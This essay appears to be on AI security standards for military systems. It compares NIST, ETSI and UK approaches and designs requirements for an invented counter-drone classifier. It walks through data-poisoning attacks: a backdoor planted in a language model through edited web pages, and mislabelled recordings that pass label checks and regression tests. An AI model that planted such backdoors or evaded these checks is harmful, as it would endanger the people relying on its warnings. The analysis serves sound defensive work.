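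This gap exists because civil security standards mainly protect an organisation's information and services, and most organisations can switch off a compromised system for a day. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants can go back to reading the applications, but a drone crew looking for missile launchers can't wait a day for its system to be restored.

None of the civil proposals sets a numeric threshold for performance under attack or a maximum recovery time. This omission is reasonable. The ETSI standard, for example, has to work for both a shop's chatbot and a power company's control system, and no single percentage would suit both. RAND's security levels also leave out the probability of success.

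Omitting the number becomes a problem when nobody applying the standard has to supply it. NIST's catalogue handles this best because it contains explicit blanks. An organisation that adopts CP-10 has to enter a recovery time, and an auditor can see whether it did. The ETSI standard has no blanks, so a developer can comply with every provision without choosing a number. A sponsor who uses the ETSI standard should therefore add an annex that states the attacker, metric and threshold for each "shall" about withstanding or recovering from attacks.

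None of the civil documents defines the attacker either. They don't specify whether the system must withstand someone who has its weights, or how much of a truck that person may cover to fool the system. A developer can therefore choose a weak attack for its own security assessment and truthfully report that the system passed. The military test manuals are stronger on this point because they require a red team that imitates a particular enemy.

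### Is AI ordinary software?

These documents reflect a disagreement about whether AI is software to which existing controls apply with some additions, or something different that needs its own requirements.

NIST is developing guidelines for AI "based on existing resources and frameworks", according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. SAFE-AI and the Pentagon's tailoring guide follow the same approach. ETSI (2026), however, calls AI "a distinct cybersecurity challenge", and the British government justified its code by pointing to AI's "distinct differences to software". The draft European standard goes furthest in separating AI security from other cybersecurity. According to *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, the draft addresses the security of AI systems "and not conventional cybersecurity".

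The two camps overlap. Megas and colleagues describe the weaknesses of AI as more opaque and harder to predict than those of other computer systems, and add that some are inherent in the model or its training data. The British government tells readers to treat its AI code as an addendum to its code for ordinary software. Both camps would keep passwords, patches and access logs, but they disagree about whether the AI-specific measures are minor additions to ordinary software security or a separate subject.

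The practical case for NIST's approach is strong. Organisations already have staff, tools and auditors for the existing catalogue, and most attacks on an AI system's surroundings are ordinary ones, including most of the ways to steal weights that RAND lists. A separate AI standard may also lead organisations to set up a separate AI team, with nobody checking for problems that neither that team nor the existing security team covers.

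Supporters of separate requirements can reply that attacks on learned systems often don't involve an intruder, so an auditor using the usual checklist may find every item met and conclude that the system is safe. A dedicated requirement at least forces someone to consider whether the system can withstand these attacks. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* reports that the British consultation drew 123 responses, with 80 percent supporting the government's approach and 11 percent opposing it. This is decent evidence that organisations want such a document, but it doesn't show whether the document stops attacks.

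Poisoned public data is a good test of existing standards and laws because it is where AI looks least like ordinary software. Suppose an attacker edits 250 public web pages to plant a backdoor in any language model trained on them. The edits stay up for three hours on 4 March, and a developer's program downloads the pages in that time. The army later uses the developer's model to summarise reports. In November a researcher publishes a list of the altered pages.

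In March, the ordinary controls see nothing wrong, because the program is allowed to download pages. NIST's list of possible additions includes one control that would help, which restricts inputs to trusted sources, but applying it strictly would rule out most of the web. (It fits NIST's own example of screening job applicants even worse. The system learns from the outcome of each application, applications come from strangers, and an employer can't accept them only from people it already trusts.)

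ETSI's separate requirements don't prevent the poisoning either. Developers have to check and clean their data, but edits that read like normal prose would probably pass. The standard warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so it asks them to document where public data came from.

The joint data guidance might stop the attack, depending on when the dataset's compiler happened to visit the pages. It recommends that whoever compiles a dataset from the web attach a hash to each item, so that developers can check what they download. If the compiler saw the pages in February, the versions from 4 March won't match and the developer can reject them. If the compiler also visited on 4 March, the hashes will match and the developer will accept the poisoned pages.

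In November, a developer who followed ETSI's recommendation can use the recorded address and download time of each page to establish within minutes that the model trained on the altered versions. A developer who met only the mandatory provision may have written "public web pages, spring 2026", which is accurate but too vague to establish this. A sponsor should make ETSI's recommendation mandatory and add a hash of each page, since sites can change between two visits on the same day. The NIST profile supports the same search by calling for a record of the dataset version used in each training run.

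The next step is to remove the poison, and treating AI as ordinary software works badly here. For the outcome "Incidents are eradicated", the profile's advice on securing AI systems is that standard practices apply. Standard practice is to delete the malicious file, fix the vulnerability and restore a backup, but any backup made since training contains the same backdoor.

The draft by Megas and colleagues includes poisoned training data among the causes that eradication has to address, and recommends checking restored models for residual poisoning. Both pieces of advice are in the column on using AI for cyber defence. The army's summariser isn't a cyber defence tool, so its owners would be reading the other column, which lacks them. Adding them there would be an easy improvement, though the comment period on the draft has closed.

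ETSI does little better at this stage. Its provisions require a recovery plan and security updates "where possible", but don't address what to do with a model that has learned from bad data. Like NIST, ETSI offers no solution to this problem, because nobody has a reliable one short of retraining.

In this case, ETSI's view fits the problem better, while NIST's view better fits the available remedies. The measures that help, such as version records, hashes and download times, are familiar to any good software team. But ordinary software practice lacks a way to limit the damage from a flaw that the developer can't find or remove. For the summariser, a requirement to do this would cap how many urgent items it may omit when someone uses the trigger, and set a deadline for replacing the model. Neither NIST nor ETSI has written such a requirement, so the army would have to write it into the contract.

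## What would a full set of requirements look like for one system?

An air base wants a system that warns it of approaching drones. Radar and cameras monitor the sky, and a learned classifier labels each moving object as a drone or something harmless, usually a bird. The developer retrains the classifier every month on recordings from the base. The base and the system are invented, and all their numbers and dates are illustrative.

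The choice of sensors is typical. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) examined data on 144 products and found radar in 55 percent and ordinary cameras in 47 percent. Radar works at night, but small drones reflect little of its signal, and an enemy can jam it. Cameras show more detail but do badly in darkness and fog. Many drones and birds look alike on radar and camera, so the base wants a classifier.

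The sponsor first has to work out how much warning the base needs. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CWA 18150* (2024), a European test method for drone detection, this depends on the site's security procedures, the drone's top speed and the nearest place it could take off unseen. At this base, getting everyone into shelter and closing the hangars takes 90 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time, so the alarm has to sound before the drone gets closer than that. The nearest place it could take off unseen is 3 kilometres away, which gives the system 60 seconds to recognise it.

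Without the classifier, the base would rely on a program that applies written rules about speed and flight path, and on an operator with a camera. The program takes 30 seconds longer than the classifier to tell a drone from a bird, and the operator takes another 10 seconds to confirm. That leaves 50 seconds of warning, which is enough for people to reach shelter but not to close the hangars.

### Category 3 or category 4?

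| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mission type | 3 | A tactical system that the base needs from the first hours of a war |
| Adversary threat tier | 3 | A well-resourced state |
| Cyber dependency | 4 | A learned component, and a monthly exchange of data with the developer |
| Impact of compromise | 3 | The base loses warning time but can still fly its aircraft |

Under the high-water mark, the highest score sets the category, so the system is in category 4. A panel of experts might reasonably put it in category 3, because only the dependency score is a 4, the sensors have no internet connection, and the base can fall back on the rules and the operator. The sponsor wouldn't then have to accept any risk in writing, because category 3 is no lower than the threat tier.

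The experts' argument depends on a fallback that nobody has tested. The sponsor should therefore choose category 4, and reconsider if the base performs well using the fallback in an exercise. Category 4 is likely to cost more. In Pitcher's summary, a category 3 system must implement mitigations, while a category 4 system must implement the "best available" ones.

The score provides little information about attacks on the classifier, so the sponsor adds a separate threat statement. The adversary can fly anything past the base, and some of those flights will end up in the training data. It has a copy of the weights but not the keys that the developer and the base use to sign files.

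### Seven attributes and three omissions

The sponsor selects seven attributes (CSA-01, CSA-04, CSA-05 and CSA-07 to CSA-10), which is within the recommended range for both categories. Category 4 programmes usually omit CSA-04, which covers stored data, but this one needs it to protect the recordings and the weights.

The sponsor leaves out CSA-02, on detectability, which Pitcher calls the "most costly and least likely" of the ten. An enemy can detect the radar's signals, but it could find the air base on a map anyway, and turning down the radar would give the base less warning.

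CSA-03, on communications, is unnecessary here because the base's network already encrypts all the links. According to Pitcher's briefing, sponsors who rely on another system this way should name that system and state how it meets the requirement. If the developer later adds cameras with their own radio links, the sponsor should put CSA-03 back.

The sponsor also omits CSA-06, because the network already closes unused ports. This is the riskiest omission, because a technician's laptop may connect directly to a sensor and bypass the network. If there is money for an eighth attribute, it should be CSA-06.

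### Rewriting a bad requirement

The sponsor's first draft of the sensor requirement reads: "The system shall be robust to adversarial attack." It doesn't specify an attacker, a function or a passing result. A contractor could add random noise to a few photographs, show that the classifier still works and claim to have met the requirement.

The sponsor then tries "The system shall detect all drones." CEN-CENELEC gives a similar example, with the words "no missed detections". No number of test flights could prove this, and a system that sounded the alarm for every pigeon would comply. Elsewhere CEN-CENELEC more usefully asks the user to set maximum rates for false alarms and missed drones. (Its template for missed drones says "no less than" where it should say "no more than". A contractor who took this literally would have to miss some.)

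The third draft has numbers: "The system shall sound the alarm for at least 70 percent of drones, with no more than five false alarms a day." It still leaves out the test conditions, which can greatly change the result. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, tested a detector that listens for the radio link between a drone and its controller. It had a balanced accuracy of 99.2 percent at telling active links from background signals. But when a controller was on without a linked drone, the detector wrongly reported a link in 30 of 60 scans. The sponsor should therefore list what must be present when testers count false alarms, such as flocks of birds and controllers without drones.

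Detection also depends on the type of drone. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of camera-based detection, reports results by the drone's size in the image because performance depends strongly on it. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) tested a radar that can pick up the motion of propellers. With a clear view, the radar detected 60 to 97 percent of flights, depending on the drone, and did worst on a small one. It averaged 81 percent over the five drones, so it would meet a 70 percent threshold for drones in general while missing two in five flights by the hardest type to detect.

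The final version reads: "When the attacker has the weights, knows the defences and may repaint a drone or attach up to 100 grams of material to it, the system shall sound the alarm at a distance of at least 1.8 kilometres for at least 70 percent of approaches in each listed group of drones, by day and by night, with no more than five false alarms a day."

### The eight requirements

| Requirement | Attribute | Text |
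|---|---|---|
| Access | CSA-01 | An attacker with one operator's login shall be unable to change the weights, the training labels or the alarm settings. |
| Data | CSA-04 | When an attacker can write to the data store without a signing key and can fly objects past the base, training shall use no recording altered after signing, and staff shall correct at least 98 percent of wrong labels before training. |
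| Weights | CSA-04 | When an attacker can write to the base's computers but has no signing key, the system shall load no altered weights. |
| Sensors | CSA-05 | The final version above. |
| Detection | CSA-07 | When the attacker knows the classifier and the written rules, the system shall alert the operator to at least 75 percent of the drones that the classifier takes for birds, in time to leave 50 seconds' warning, and shall request no more than 20 needless checks a day. |
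| Continued operation | CSA-05, CSA-08 | When an attacker controls the classifier's computer, the base shall switch to its fallback within two minutes of the commander's order, and for up to 30 days shall get at least 50 seconds' warning of 75 percent of drones. |
| Recovery | CSA-09 | Within four hours of a report that a recording is poisoned, the base shall run the latest stored version whose training did not include it. |
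| Updates | CSA-10 | A new version shall enter service only after running beside the old one for seven days, and only if, in every listed group, it finds at most two percentage points fewer drones than the last version to pass a full red-team test. |

Coen and Benn distinguish four ways to verify a requirement: inspecting the equipment and documents, watching a demonstration, analysing data or models, and running a test that measures performance under controlled conditions. Most of these requirements need a test.

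| Requirement | Attack condition | Metric | Threshold | Verification | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One stolen login | Forbidden changes | None in 40 hours of attempts | Test by a red team | Two staff members work together |
| Data | Write access without a key; flights past the base | Planted recordings that reach training | 0 of 500 altered; at most 10 of 500 mislabelled | Test with planted recordings | Correctly labelled recordings that still mislead the classifier |
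| Weights | Write access without a key | Altered copies loaded | 0 of 1,000 | Test | The weights had a flaw before signing |
| Sensors | Attacker has the weights and may modify the drone | Approaches with a timely alarm; false alarms | 70 percent per group; five a day | Test flights, then 14 days of counting at the base | A better disguise, or a jammed radar |
| Detection | Attacker knows the classifier and the rules | Missed drones shown to the operator in time; needless checks | 75 percent; 20 a day | Test with the classifier forced to answer "bird" | Drones that fly like birds |
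| Continued operation | Attacker controls the classifier's computer | Switching time; drones with 50 seconds' warning | Two minutes; 75 percent for 30 days | Demonstration of the switch, test flights and a 30-day exercise | Hangars stay open |
| Recovery | A poisoned recording of any age | Time from report to clean version | Four hours | Demonstration with a recording the tester picks | Nobody notices the poison |
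| Updates | Poisoned training data | Extra misses on 2,000 stored recordings per group; days of parallel running | 40; seven | Analysis of every version | A flaw that affects few stored recordings |

To pass the sensor requirement with 95 percent confidence, the system must give a timely alarm for at least 78 of 100 approaches in each group. Testing three groups by day and by night takes 600 flights. The controlled flights allow a fair comparison between products, and the two weeks at the base show how the system performs in real weather and around birds. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* explains that a test method needs both kinds of evidence, although the two goals conflict.

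The sponsor also has to find a red team that can attack a classifier. Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems are to develop that skill under SABER, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*.

To meet the detection requirement, the system runs the written rules all the time and compares their answers with the classifier's. If the rules indicate a drone and the classifier a bird, the operator looks through the camera before anyone sounds the alarm. Upadhyay and colleagues similarly let their detector defer a decision instead of always answering yes or no. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on the classifier's own uncertainty as the warning sign. When a drone detector was confident, a separate measure of its uncertainty was no better at identifying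 errors than the detection score itself.

### Unchanged, reworded and new

The access and weights requirements carry over unchanged from ordinary software. A stolen login works the same way here as on a supply server, and the developer can sign the weights file like any other. Some of the usual flexibility in meeting requirements also applies. Pitcher notes that guards, identity checks and access logs can serve the purpose of a two-step login on a weapon system, so the base may not need to replace its consoles.

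Four requirements needed rewording:

- The detection requirement counts wrong answers as anomalies and limits needless checks, neither of which is in the standard text of CSA-07.
- The continued-operation requirement extends CSA-08 by letting the commander switch off a critical component, the classifier, on mere suspicion.
- The recovery requirement starts the clock when someone reports the poison, and it defines a clean version by its training data.
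- The updates requirement states when the base must not install a new version, whereas CSA-10 is mainly about installing patches quickly.

The data and sensor requirements are new. Signing recordings is ordinary practice, but the data requirement also has to address wrong labels that change what the program does, which have no equivalent in ordinary software. There is also no settled method for checking such data. The US Army wants to learn how to certify that training data are complete and how to evaluate learned systems where ordinary software traceability isn't available, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance*. The sensor requirement is new because the standard text of the attributes doesn't cover a drone that fools the classifier without touching the network.

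### Poisoned recordings in the June update

Engineers can work through an attack on paper before anyone signs a contract. The Pentagon's method is the cyber table top, which DoW (2026) presents as a way to find cyber risks early.

Suppose the base makes 6,000 recordings in June, and an adversary has got 300 of them, all showing one type of small drone, into the data with the label "bird". Two people check every label on 1 and 2 July. If they meet the data requirement, they correct at least 294 of the 300. So many errors about one type of drone should also make them suspicious. The developer holds back the update, the May version stays in service, and the base keeps its full 90 seconds of warning.

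Now suppose the drone is only a speck in the pictures and both people accept the wrong labels. The developer trains the June version on 3 July and signs it. The weights requirement does not help, because nobody altered the file after signing.

The next chance to stop the attack comes on 4 July, when testers run the June version on the stored recordings. Of the 2,000 recordings of small drones, only 30 show the poisoned type. The last version to pass a red-team test detected 27 of those, and the June version detects none. Missing those 27 lowers the detection rate for small drones by only 1.35 percentage points, so the June version passes. It then runs beside the May version for seven days, during which the adversary keeps its drones away. It enters service on 12 July.

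On 24 July, a drone of the type targeted by the poisoning approaches. The classifier classifies it as a bird, but the written rules give a different result. The operator sees the drone on camera and sounds the alarm, and the commander orders the fallback for all drones. Three days later, analysts identify a poisoned recording, and within another four hours the base is running the May version.

| From | Warning of the poisoned type | Warning of other drones |
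|---|---|---|
| Before 12 July | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 12 July | 50 seconds, if the written rules catch it | 90 seconds |
| 24 July | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 27 July | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |

If the system meets the detection requirement, the base therefore has reduced warning of one type of drone for 12 days without knowing it, and then of all drones for another 76 hours. The threshold allows the system to overlook a quarter of the drones that the classifier misses, and the base might get no warning of those.

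The groups in the updates requirement are also too broad, so the average can hide a version's failure on a whole drone type. Applying the two-point limit to each type wouldn't work, because one extra miss in 30 recordings would exceed it. The sponsor could instead add a limit of five extra misses per type. The June version misses 27, so it would have failed on 4 July.

### False alarms, delay and cost

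If one hostile drone comes each week and the system raises five false alarms a day, about one alarm in 36 is real. If each false alarm stops work for ten minutes, the base loses 50 minutes a day. The sponsor could ask for fewer false alarms, but the developer would probably achieve that by making the classifier less ready to raise an alarm, so it would miss more drones. This is one reason to send doubtful cases to an operator, since 20 checks of ten seconds each take less than four minutes a day.

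The operator is probably the biggest running cost. Someone has to be at the camera all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least five people once leave is included. Checking labels takes far less staff time. At ten seconds per label, two people need about 33 hours a month between them.

The checks also delay the classifier's response to new drones. If a new type first appears on 1 June, the version trained on it enters service 41 days later, and the checks account for ten of those days. Seven of the ten are for running the versions side by side, which is useful for finding accidental faults but didn't reveal the poisoning in the example because the adversary stayed away. The base could instead run both versions for three days and spend an afternoon flying one drone of each known type past them, a test that would have exposed the June version.

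The sponsor should also ask whether the base needs monthly retraining. With quarterly updates, the system could take 102 days to learn a new type of drone, but an adversary would have four updates a year to poison instead of twelve. A single red team would also have time to test every version in full, though that would delay each version by about another three months. Unless the drones around the base change very quickly, it would be sensible to start with quarterly updates and let the commander request an extra one when a new type appears.
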